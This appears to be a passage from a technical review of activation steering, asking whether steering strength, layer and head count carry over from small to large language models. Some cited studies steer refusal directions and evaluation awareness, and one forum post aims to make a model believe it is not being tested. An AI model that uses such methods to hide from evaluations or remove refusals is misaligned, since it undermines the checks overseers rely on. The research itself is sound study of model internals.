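The number of concepts predicted to be steerable grows up to 2.8B and then levels off. The prediction is based on whether a measurement on the unsteered model exceeds a threshold. The last column gives the effect of actual steering. The paper describes it as a roughly 3.4-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest, but the whole increase happens between 160M and 410M. The effect then falls and recovers, ending no higher than it was at 410M.

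Width is almost the only difference between the 2.8B and 6.9B models, so they are the most useful pair here. The experiment added the difference-of-means vector, equivalent to α = 1, in both models. If the µP derivation applied to them, α = 1 would be the same relative strength in each. The average effect rose by about a quarter, from 0.030 in the 2.8B model to 0.037 in the 6.9B model. This doesn't suggest that the wider model responds less to steering, but testing a single coefficient can't show whether the best coefficient is the same for both.

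The smallest models are a more practical concern. If steering hardly changes the 160M model's output for most concepts, the strength that scores best on it is mostly determined by noise, so the source model has to be large enough for steering to change the behaviour at all.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper rise in the effect of steering as models get larger. Li, Bai and colleagues steered Qwen3 models along six directions, including one for whether the model treats a prompt as a test and one for how much effort it puts into an answer. The average size of the effect on a composite score of the model's answers was 0.06 at 0.6B, 0.17 at 14B, 0.18 at 30B and 0.47 at 235B.

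Several things other than sensitivity could explain this. Li and colleagues took their steering directions from classifiers, and in the 0.6B model the classifiers were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering along such a poor direction would do little in a model of any size. Li and colleagues also ignored the sign of each effect when averaging, so random noise and effects opposite to the intended ones counted toward the average. The strongest effect in the 14B model, −0.50 for evaluation awareness, was one of these opposite effects. The samples were small, with 16 answers per condition.

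Li and colleagues also steered with unusually low strength, using unit-length vectors with a coefficient of 1. Kelkar and colleagues needed coefficients in the hundreds or thousands for unit-length vectors in models of about 30 billion parameters. The rising scores are weak evidence that larger models need less steering. Li and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and describe steerability as depending on the direction, not on scale.

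### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A large model might also respond to steering at first and then return to its task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks and school topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

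McKenzie and colleagues used another language model to find explicit restarts and to score each attempt. When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of about 4,900 answers. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

This evidence comes from one large model, the only one above 27 billion parameters, and it differed from the others in more than size. Its training was different, and the researchers steered it at a layer 41% of the way up, compared with 48% to 62% in the other models. They chose that layer partly because the recoveries were easier to see there, and they acknowledge that this could bias the comparison. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model could correct the disturbance, which would favour recovery at any size.

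Other experiments in the paper show that prompting and fine-tuning also affect how often models restart. Instructing the 70B model to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the share of its answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

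The main trigger for the restarts seems to be the text the model has already written, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector to restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the 70B model, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

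It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered answers scored 8.7 out of 100 with no on-topic text before them, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 when they continued from the model's own correction. On-topic text alone accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the correction is a more helpful piece of text than the ordinary passage, or because the model partly counteracts the steering internally.

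Explicit recovery is too rare to explain the decline that Ali and colleagues found. Even if every recovery removed the steering completely, it would affect fewer than one answer in 25. Ali and colleagues also measured the probability of a single answer, so the model had no opportunity to restart. But models may also return to the topic without explicitly restarting. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these silent returns, but gave up when their automatic judge rated many answers as recovered that a human did not.

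The experiment can't show whether the 70B model needed stronger steering. The researchers set the strength separately for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 in every model, which removed any difference in the required strength. The 70B model recovered most often slightly below that strength. Stronger steering mostly produced repetitive text.

An engineer who reuses a steering strength on a larger model should therefore check whole answers, not just the first few words. The model is probably most likely to restart its answer when the steering conflicts with the user's request. McKenzie and colleagues avoided abstract directions because models have trouble recognizing steering along them as abnormal. A vector for politeness or caution may therefore trigger fewer restarts than one for body positions.

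### A narrower usable range?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the gap between steering that a model recovers from and steering that makes it incoherent will close as models become more capable. The author tested this on Gemma 3 models of several sizes by asking what type of bird a caracara is and steering them to answer "owl" instead of "falcon", the correct answer. At each steering strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple programming questions the model failed. The range of usable strengths shrank as the models grew, and the largest ones became incoherent before they ever answered "owl". Two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

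If this held generally, settings could not be carried over to a large enough model, because no strength would work on it. The evidence is thin, though. The caracara vector came from a single pair of sentences, one with "owl" and the other with "hawk", so it was probably very noisy. Both words were wrong answers, so there was no reason to expect the vector to point away from "falcon". Five programming questions are also a crude measure of damage.

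Using a false fact as the steering target may matter most. The author chose this to imitate making a model believe it is not being tested, but concedes in the comments that false facts may be unusually hard to steer toward. The author's main explanation is that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy, which a single vector can't easily override. That explanation would not apply to changing a model's tone or its willingness to refuse. One commenter reports testing a different steering method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters without finding a clear limit.

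*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) offers a possible reason for the usable range to narrow. It describes regions of the residual stream within which small changes hardly affect the output. When the experimenters gradually changed one prompt's activation into another's, the output stayed nearly the same and then changed quickly at a boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and in models with more training.

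These measurements were made after the first layer, by moving between natural activations, so the result may not apply to a steering vector added halfway through the model. If it does, the output would change more gradually with steering strength in a small model and more abruptly in a large one. A strength 20% too low would then lose only part of the effect in the small model but could leave the large model's output almost unchanged. The engineer would need to test more closely spaced strengths on the large model, even if the best relative strength were the same for both.

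## Is the best layer at the same relative depth in every model?

Suppose steering works best at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, and an engineer wants to steer an 80-layer model. Copying the index gives layer 13, but keeping the relative depth (13/32, or about 0.41) gives layer 33, which is 20 layers later.

### Why relative depth might be the right coordinate

Suppose each of a model's L layers adds a small step to the residual stream, with a size proportional to 1/L:

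h after layer ℓ + 1 = h after layer ℓ + (1/L) × F(h, ℓ/L)

Here F is the update, which changes smoothly with the relative depth ℓ/L. Each layer is like one of the short straight steps used to approximate a smooth curve. An 80-layer model would then follow the same curve as a 32-layer model in finer steps, and both would reach the same point at the same ℓ/L. The later layers of either model would process a steering vector added there in a similar way.

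CompleteP, the training parametrization that multiplies each block's output by 1/L, comes close to this picture. Without such a rule, a deeper model's extra layers need not be spread evenly. Its first ten layers could process words and grammar, as in the small model, and all the additional layers could be in the middle. Both models would still go through the same stages, but at different relative depths.

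### Do the layers of small and large models match?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B by training linear maps to predict the large model's activations from the small model's, using every pairing of one layer from each model. The predictions were generally best between layers at the same relative depth, so the paper describes the large model as a "stretched out" version of the small one. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also concludes that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. However, the linear maps cover only one pair of models, and some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others.

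In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, for every text and layer, listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Two layers match if their lists overlap. For a text about ice climbing, the lists from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven of the ten texts in common. In every pair of models, the lists overlapped more between layers at roughly corresponding depths than between other layers.

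This is weaker support for relative depth than it seems. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the ice-climbing example matches a relative depth of 0.31 with one of 0.48. The statistical test is also lenient. It compares layer pairs inside a diagonal band with those outside it, and the band gets wider as the difference in layer count grows. Between a 32-layer and an 80-layer model, each small-model layer has 49 large-model layers inside the band. For layer 13, these include both layer 13, which has the same number, and layer 33, which is at about the same relative depth, so the test can't show which way of matching layers is better.

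Wolfram and Schein's comparison of Mistral 7B (32 layers) with Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) suggests an answer between matching layers by number and matching them by relative depth. The early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the large model corresponded to a few in the small one. They report that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one, perhaps because every model has to parse its input. If this holds exactly, layer 13 of the small model corresponds to layer 13 of the large one. If the match is one to one up to layer 15 and the remaining layers stretch evenly, layer 18 of the small model corresponds to about layer 26 of the large one, whereas relative depth gives layer 45.

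The best steering layers in 32-layer models are often between layers 11 and 16, where the two rules disagree strongly. But layers that match on web text may not match for behaviours that come from chat training. Wolfram and Schein found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers matched much less on prompts containing instructions. Layers with similar activations may also respond differently to steering, so the layers selected in steering experiments are more direct evidence.

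### The layers that experiments selected

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) has the largest collection of such layers. It reports which layer supplied the best refusal vector in each of 13 chat models from five families. The table lists these results alongside those of three other papers.

| Source | Models | Target | How the layer was selected | Relative depth |
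|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | Refusal | Largest change in answer probability, all layers tried | About 0.4 |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 models, 1.8B to 72B | Refusal | Best-scoring vector, last fifth of layers excluded | 0.26–0.78 |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Seven behaviours | Largest combined gain from steering in both directions | 0.35–0.52 |
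| Raj | Qwen2.5 7B | Seven behaviours | Same | 0.63–0.70 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Concepts such as Paris | Largest average effect at depths of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 | About 0.8 |

Raj divides the layer index by one less than the number of layers, which raises the values slightly. The agreement among Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 models is limited evidence for a shared best depth, because 0.8 was the deepest of only three options. Neighbouring options were also eight layers apart in the 40-layer 14B model. When Wu and colleagues tried six depths on four models, the effect increased with depth and peaked in the late layers, so the best depth may be beyond 0.8 and could differ between sizes.

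### The effect of size within a family

Arditi and colleagues' results allow a comparison of sizes within each family under one selection rule.

| Family | Selected layer / number of layers | Relative depth | Spread | Spread in layers of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 14/32; 13B: 26/40; 70B: 21/80 | 0.44; 0.65; 0.26 | 0.39 | 31 |
| Qwen | 1.8B: 15/24; 7B: 17/32; 14B: 23/40; 72B: 62/80 | 0.63; 0.53; 0.58; 0.78 | 0.24 | About 20 |
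| Llama 3 | 8B: 12/32; 70B: 25/80 | 0.38; 0.31 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Gemma | 2B: 10/18; 7B: 14/28 | 0.56; 0.50 | 0.06 | About 2 |
| Yi | 6B: 20/32; 34B: 37/60 | 0.63; 0.62 | 0.01 | Less than 1 |

The relative depth of the best layer shows no common trend with model size. It varies little between sizes in three families, but in Llama 2 it varies by more than a third of the largest model's depth.

Predicting the selected layer in each family's largest model from the one in its smallest gives an average error of about 7 layers if the relative depth is kept, and about 18 if the layer index is copied. Keeping the relative depth is more accurate in every family except Llama 2, where it predicts layer 35, copying the index predicts layer 14, and the selected layer was 21. The selected layers in Llama 2 and Llama 3 70B (layer 25) both fall between the two predictions, which fits the idea that early layers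 match one to one and later ones are spread over more layers in the larger model. The layer selected in Qwen's 72B model doesn't fit this idea, because it was later than either rule predicts. It was also close to the search's cutoff at 80% of the depth, so an even later layer may have worked better.

The irregular Llama 2 depths probably have more to do with the selection rule than with model size. Ali and colleagues studied refusal in the same three models and found a peak at about 0.4 of the layer count in each. That is about layer 16 in the 13B model, compared with layer 26 in Arditi and colleagues' table, and about layer 32 in the 70B model, compared with layer 21. The results may differ partly because Ali and colleagues looked for the layer where adding a vector had the largest effect, while Arditi and colleagues looked for the layer that supplied the best vector.

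A steering vector need not be added at the layer it came from. In Llama 3.3 70B, McKenzie and colleagues took vectors for learned features from layer 50 but got better results by adding them at layer 33.

### The effect of family and behaviour

Among Raj's four models, the best layer for refusal was layer 13 in both Llama models and in Mistral, which all have 32 layers, but layer 18 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. The four models are about the same size, so size explains little of this difference. An engineer who applied Llama's relative depth to Qwen would have steered it at about layer 11, seven layers too early.

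The best layers for the seven behaviours were within two layers of one another in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and within four in Llama 3.1. The best layer therefore depends more on the source model's family than on the behaviour, at least when all the vectors come from the same procedure.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) used a modified steering method and found larger differences between behaviours. The best layer for refusal was 8 in a Mistral model and 10 in a Llama model, while the best layer for toxicity was 21 in Mistral and 20 in Llama. A Qwen model showed the reverse order, with refusal at layer 20 and toxicity at layer 10. These layers are uncertain because, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, steering backfired in 25% to 71% of cases even at the best layer.

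The best layer can also depend on how steering is scored. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), layer 48 was slightly better than the others when the score was a difference in log-probability, and layer 44 was best when the score was the model's actual choice. The direction of steering also matters a little. Ali and colleagues found that steering toward refusal and steering away from it worked best two layers apart in Llama 2 7B, one layer apart in the 13B model and at the same layer in the 70B model.

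### Concepts take shape at different depths

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* attributes the differences between tasks to some concepts becoming distinguishable from the surface features of the text in later layers than others. For example, a model has to detect that a request is harmful before it can represent the request as something to refuse.

The best depth also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish refusals from wrong answers on questions about events after the models' training data ended. The classifiers worked best at layer 28 in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which is among the deepest layers of both, and at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

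The layers where answers with and without a behaviour are easiest to separate aren't always the best layers to steer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors for corrigibility in Qwen3.5 9B from the last token of each answer. Steering at the best of the three layers with the clearest separation scored 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.93 at the best layer overall.

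### Late changes have less computation left to act on them

A vector added at layer 10 of 32 passes through 22 more layers, which can turn it into a coherent change in the answer, while one added at layer 30 passes through only two.

The second half of a model also seems to do a different kind of work from the first. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half. They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked for effects on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. The second-half layers still affected the token the model was about to produce, so they conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction.

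This suggests that the best layer depends on how much text the engineer wants to change. A vector added at a late layer can make a particular word more likely to come next, but it probably influences later words mainly through the text already written. A vector added earlier can also change the information later tokens receive through attention. Wu and colleagues scored steering by the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" right after a neutral prompt. Late layers are well suited to raising that score, which may partly explain why they found the best layer at a relative depth near 0.8. Their result may therefore be a poor guide to the best layer for changing the tone of a long answer.

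Steering at ordinary strengths can stop working very close to the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered Gemma 2 models with learned features. Steerability collapsed at 92% of the 2B model's depth, and most features needed coefficients beyond the tested range at 86% of the 9B model's depth. The paper attributes the 2B result to the residual stream vectors being much longer at that depth. If so, setting steering strength in proportion to their length would remove some of the apparent layer effect.

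### Late layers may change the letter and not the behaviour

Many experiments use multiple-choice questions to choose the layer. A vector can improve the score by making the model more likely to output a particular answer letter, without changing its judgment.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects with questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, for example so that A meant expected. A vector that encodes the idea "expected" should now steer the model towards A, while one that encodes the letter should still steer it towards C.

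The tests covered four depths in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in the gap between the probabilities of two options. The third column is the second minus the fourth.

| Relative depth | Push toward the original letter | Push toward the intended meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.126 | −0.061 |
| 0.625 | 0.130 | 0.032 | +0.098 |
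| 0.75 | 0.215 | −0.021 | +0.236 |
| 0.875 | 0.160 | −0.048 | +0.208 |

Halfway through the models, the vectors moved the answer more toward the intended meaning than toward the old letter. At the three later depths they moved it more toward the old letter, and from a relative depth of 0.75 onward the average shift toward the intended meaning was slightly negative. With the original letters, the two effects coincide, so the engineer can't tell them apart. A search that used only those letters could select a late layer where the vector hardly affects the model's judgment.

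Gao and colleagues gave the vectors the same length at every depth, so the relative push was probably stronger at the earlier layers. A weak push is therefore unlikely to explain the small letter effect at 0.50. They also traced the letter effect to where they recorded the activations. When they built the vectors from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the push toward the letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004.

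The pattern didn't hold on a dataset of everyday actions that are bad, acceptable or good, where steering favored the intended meaning under all five reassignments of the letters. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers in that test, which fits the trend with depth, but the different dataset could also explain the result.

This problem should be smaller in the standard CAA datasets. In the versions that Hundia and colleagues used, the behaviour is option A as often as it is option B, so a preference for either letter should mostly cancel when the engineer averages the differences. Raj's later optimum in Qwen2.5 is therefore probably not just a letter effect. An easy way to check would be to test the chosen layer with reassigned letters or on open-ended answers.

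### How much does a wrong layer cost?

Some evidence suggests that steering a few layers away from the best layer works almost as well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steered five adjacent layers together because the effect was spread across neighbouring layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the middle layer in seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because middle layers were expected to hold the richest representations. Steering there produced text that resembled each model's fine-tuning data. A fixed relative depth can therefore be good enough for some purposes, although that paper tuned the steering strength separately.

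Hundia and colleagues measured more directly how much of the gain from steering is lost when the layer is chosen by separability, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They retuned the strength at every layer, so the differences in score come mostly from the layer. In multiple-choice tests, steering at the single most separable layer kept a median of 83% of the gain available at the best layer. Choosing the best of the three most separable layers kept 97%. For open-ended text, the figures were 89% and 100% with vectors averaged over whole answers.

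Some losses were much larger than the medians. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.28 without steering. Steering it with hallucination vectors built from the prompt alone raised the score to 0.44 at the most separable layer and 0.97 at the best one, so using the most separable layer missed more than three quarters of the possible gain. Each test set had only 32 or 50 questions, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

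Steering too late can also do more harm than steering too early. Given the steep drop around layer 17 in the original CAA experiments, steering Llama 2 7B four layers too late would have lost much of the effect. If relative depth holds, the same drop would cover about ten layers in an 80-layer model. That allows a larger error in layers but not in relative depth, and the misses of 14 layers in Llama 2 70B and 12 in Qwen 72B could still lose much of the effect.

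An engineer can use relative depth to narrow the search for the best layer in the target model. In all five of Arditi and colleagues' families, the relative depth of the selected layer differed by less than 0.2 between the smallest and largest models. In an 80-layer model, searching 0.2 either side of the smaller model's relative depth covers about 33 layers. If neighbouring layers work about equally well, testing every fourth layer takes eight or nine tests per steering strength instead of 80. This range is less reliable when the source model comes from another family. In Raj's experiments, the best layers for refusal in Llama and Qwen2.5 were 0.25 apart in relative depth, so the search would have missed the best layer.

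## Does the number of heads, features or layers grow with the model?

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads and Llama 2 70B has 5,120. An engineer who steers 48 heads in the smaller model could steer 48 in the larger one, or keep the fraction the same and steer 240. Either way, the engineer has to rank the larger model's heads from scratch, because a head in one model has no fixed counterpart in a separately trained model. Only the number of heads to take from the top of the ranking might carry over.

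### Ranking heads with classifiers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used a ranking of this kind to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. For every head, they trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. They kept the K heads with the most accurate classifiers and, during generation, added a push to each one:

push = α × σ × θ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 that separates true from false answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations, and a head whose output normally varies more along θ gets a larger push. They chose K = 48 heads, 4.7% of the model's total, and α = 15.

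The pushes to the steered heads in a layer add up to a single vector in the residual stream, so steering more heads (a larger K) adds more to the stream unless α is reduced. Li, Patel and colleagues found that the best α was 5 when they steered all 1,024 heads and 20 when they steered only 48. If the pushes all pointed the same way, their total would be proportional to K × α, which is 5,120 for all heads and 960 for 48. If they were at right angles to one another, it would be proportional to √K × α, which is 160 and 139. The second pair of values is much closer together, although the calculation ignores differences in σ between heads.

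Later users have mostly kept the original numbers. IBM's toolkit documentation page *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* gives 48 heads and α = 15 as the defaults for LLaMA-7B. Developers have also built the intervention permanently into several Llama models. The model card *honest llama 7B* and the card for a 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 both list the same two values, although 48 heads are only 0.9% of the total in the larger model. The 70B settings seem to be reused from the 7B model, so they are weak evidence that 48 heads is a good choice at 70B.

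### Function vectors and the 2% convention

A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without instructions or examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built such vectors from attention heads ranked by causal effect.

They first gave the model prompts with several examples of the task and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. While the model read a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They selected the heads that raised it most on average across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' recorded outputs on that task, and the engineer adds it to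 the residual stream at a single layer.

Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J, their smallest model. For larger models, they used more heads, roughly in proportion to the total number in the model.

| Model | Heads used | Heads in the model | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 | 448 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50 | 1,600 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 | 2,816 | 1.8% |
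| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 5,120 | 2.0% |

The rule worked well on the largest model. On six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given examples. The head counts came from a convention, not a search at each size, so the results don't show whether 20 or 300 heads would have done as well in the 70B model.

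### Count, fraction or effect?

If the engineer selects 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, keeping the count constant gives 20 heads in the 70B model, and keeping the fraction constant gives 100. The engineer could also go down the ranking until the selected heads account for a fixed share of the total effect, say half of the sum over all heads. This would select more heads in a model where the effect is spread out than in one where a handful of heads account for most of it.

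The effect of the strongest head fell slightly with model size, from a probability increase of about 0.053 in GPT-J to 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. If all the selected heads weakened in the same proportion, about 25 heads in the 70B model would match the summed effect of 20 in the 7B. That is much closer to a constant count than to a constant fraction. But the number of heads needed for a fixed share of the total effect also depends on the many weaker heads, whose effects Todd and colleagues show only as heat maps. Effects measured one head at a time also may not add up when the engineer uses the heads together.

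The number of heads doesn't follow model size closely, so a fraction of the heads is a less natural unit than it seems. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) followed Todd and colleagues in using the top 2% of heads, across 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. That is about 8 heads in Pythia 410M but only 3 in Pythia 1B, which has fewer and wider heads. It is 24 in the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 20 in Llama 2 7B. In the two Pythia pairs that differ almost only in width, both models in each pair have the same number of heads, so a constant count and a constant fraction give the same result.

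Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads a model needs for learning from examples by replacing the outputs of selected heads with an average. Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy in all 12 models. As the models grew, this did more damage relative to removing induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. In the 70M model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. A ranking of heads from a very small model may therefore identify a different mechanism from the one that matters in the larger model, and the best number of heads to steer could differ for that reason alone. However, the experiment measures how much a model depends on its top heads, not how many of them are needed to steer it.

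The best number of heads also depends on how they are ranked. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their average output on a task departs from their output on ordinary text. This avoids testing each head separately, and seven to ten of the top ten heads stayed the same when the prompts changed. But a causal test would not select the same ten heads, so a number tuned with one method may not suit the other.

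### The search over 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors far more widely, on eleven tasks that included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They tried eight head counts from 2 to 1,024, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64, and every layer. They compared the best result with a default close to the original recipe. The default used a strength of 1, with 2 or 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters and 2 or 64 heads in larger ones.

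The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which steering without examples recovered a given share of the model's five-example accuracy. Task vectors replace the whole residual stream at one layer with a recording from a prompt that contains examples, so there are no heads to choose.

| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
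| Function vectors, searched settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The gap between the first two rows approximates the transfer loss for a recipe designed mainly around GPT-J. After retuning the count and strength, 52% of combinations recovered at least 90%, up from 20%. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because Da Silva and colleagues selected the best of many settings on the same 50 word pairs they used to report the result.

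One comparison is evidence against any simple rule for choosing the number of heads. On the task of naming a country's capital, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with 2 heads, or 0.4% of its total. The function vector had no effect on Mistral 7B v0.3, a model of nearly the same size, until it included 128 heads, or 12.5%, and accuracy kept improving up to 512. Reusing GPT-J's count for Mistral would have given at least 64 times too few heads, and reusing its percentage would have given about 28 times too few.

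The best number of heads also depended on the task. Translation from English into other languages improved with 64 or 128 heads, while most other tasks needed fewer. Models with chat training did better than their base versions when the vector included many heads. Da Silva and colleagues think this could mean that chat training spreads information over more of the network. In GPT-J, a few heads were important for every task, but in Llama 3.1 8B the important heads varied from task to task. A number of heads tuned on one task may therefore not suit another, even in the same model.

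Even after the full search, 24% of combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy with examples, and Gemma 2 27B did especially poorly. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern linking these failures to the number of layers, the number of heads, the width or the other architectural features they examined. Task vectors were more consistent in large models, working reasonably well in all seven of those tested with at least 13 billion parameters. This suggests that an engineer working on a large model should also try steering the whole residual stream, though it does not settle whether large models are harder to steer through heads.

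Carrying over the head count would save only part of the work. Da Silva and colleagues estimate that, on the larger models, building a function vector took 4 hours per task, while searching over head count, strength and layer took 2.5 hours. Building the vector includes measuring every head's effect, which the engineer has to do on the target model whatever head count they use.

### Doing without a selection

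Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built function vectors from the difference of means between prompts with and without examples, instead of selecting heads. At the best layer and strength, steering six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with these vectors produced the right past tense 82% to 98% of the time and the right plural 85% to 100% of the time.

Todd and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for selected heads. In GPT-J, adding the average residual stream from prompts with examples gave an accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. The two studies may differ partly because a plain average includes everything normally in the stream, most of which Nadaf's subtraction removes. Nadaf also tuned the strength, whereas Todd and colleagues did not. If a difference of means works as well as selected heads, the engineer doesn't need to choose a number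 of heads.

The models also differed in how accurately they named the category a word belongs to, with 9% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Models that could already do a task fairly well without steering or examples were generally the easiest to steer toward it. Nadaf's models are all about the same size, so these results can't show a trend with scale.

### Contrasting a range of layers

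DoLa, the third method that Da Silva and colleagues tested, changes the output probabilities instead of the activations. At each step, it converts the residual stream at earlier layers into next-word probabilities and finds the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It then favours words whose probability rose between those two layers, on the theory that factual knowledge appears late in the network. The engineer chooses the range of layers to search.

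Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models. The possible ranges of layers were the lower, middle or upper half of the network, or all of it, for the smaller models, and the four quarters of the network for the three models with 70 billion parameters or more. The accuracies in the table are for TruthfulQA questions with one correct option. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers factual completions of news text.

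| Model | Accuracy without DoLa | Accuracy with DoLa | Best range, TruthfulQA | Best range, FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 50–100% | 0–50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | All | All |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | All | 0–50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | All | 0–50% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | All | All |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 25–75% | 0–50% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | All | 25–75% |
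| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 75–100% | 0–25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0–25% | 50–75% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 50–75% | 0–25% |

Only the original Llama and Pythia gained on TruthfulQA, and two of the three largest models lost accuracy. On FACTOR, Llama 7B rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and the others changed by a point or less. The paper also lists a lower starting accuracy for Qwen 2 7B, which would turn its loss into a gain, but that figure is probably a copying error because it is identical to a result with DoLa switched on.

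The best range follows no usable rule. In both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, it moved to a different part of the network when the test changed. The choice also made little difference, since the four ranges in Llama 2 70B scored within one percentage point of one another on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the method's failure to its assumption that correct and incorrect answers gain probability at different layers. In the models they examined, both gained probability at the same layer, so comparing the end of the network with an earlier point reveals little about which answer is true.

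### Neurons, features and dimensions

An engineer who steers a constant fraction of individual neurons would steer 6.5 times as many in Llama 2 70B as in Llama 2 7B, compared with 5 times as many for heads. The 7B model has about 350,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks and the 70B model has about 2.3 million. Keeping the count constant is risky if it is very low, because Wu and colleagues' experiment with one highly selective neuron damaged the output without producing the concept.

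Learned features have no natural total, because whoever trains the separate network that finds them chooses how many it should find. A small set might contain one feature for dogs, while a larger set has one for each breed. An engineer might then need ten features in one model to make the change that a single feature made in the other, even if both models represent dogs in the same way. Comparing counts makes sense only if the sets are similarly fine-grained.

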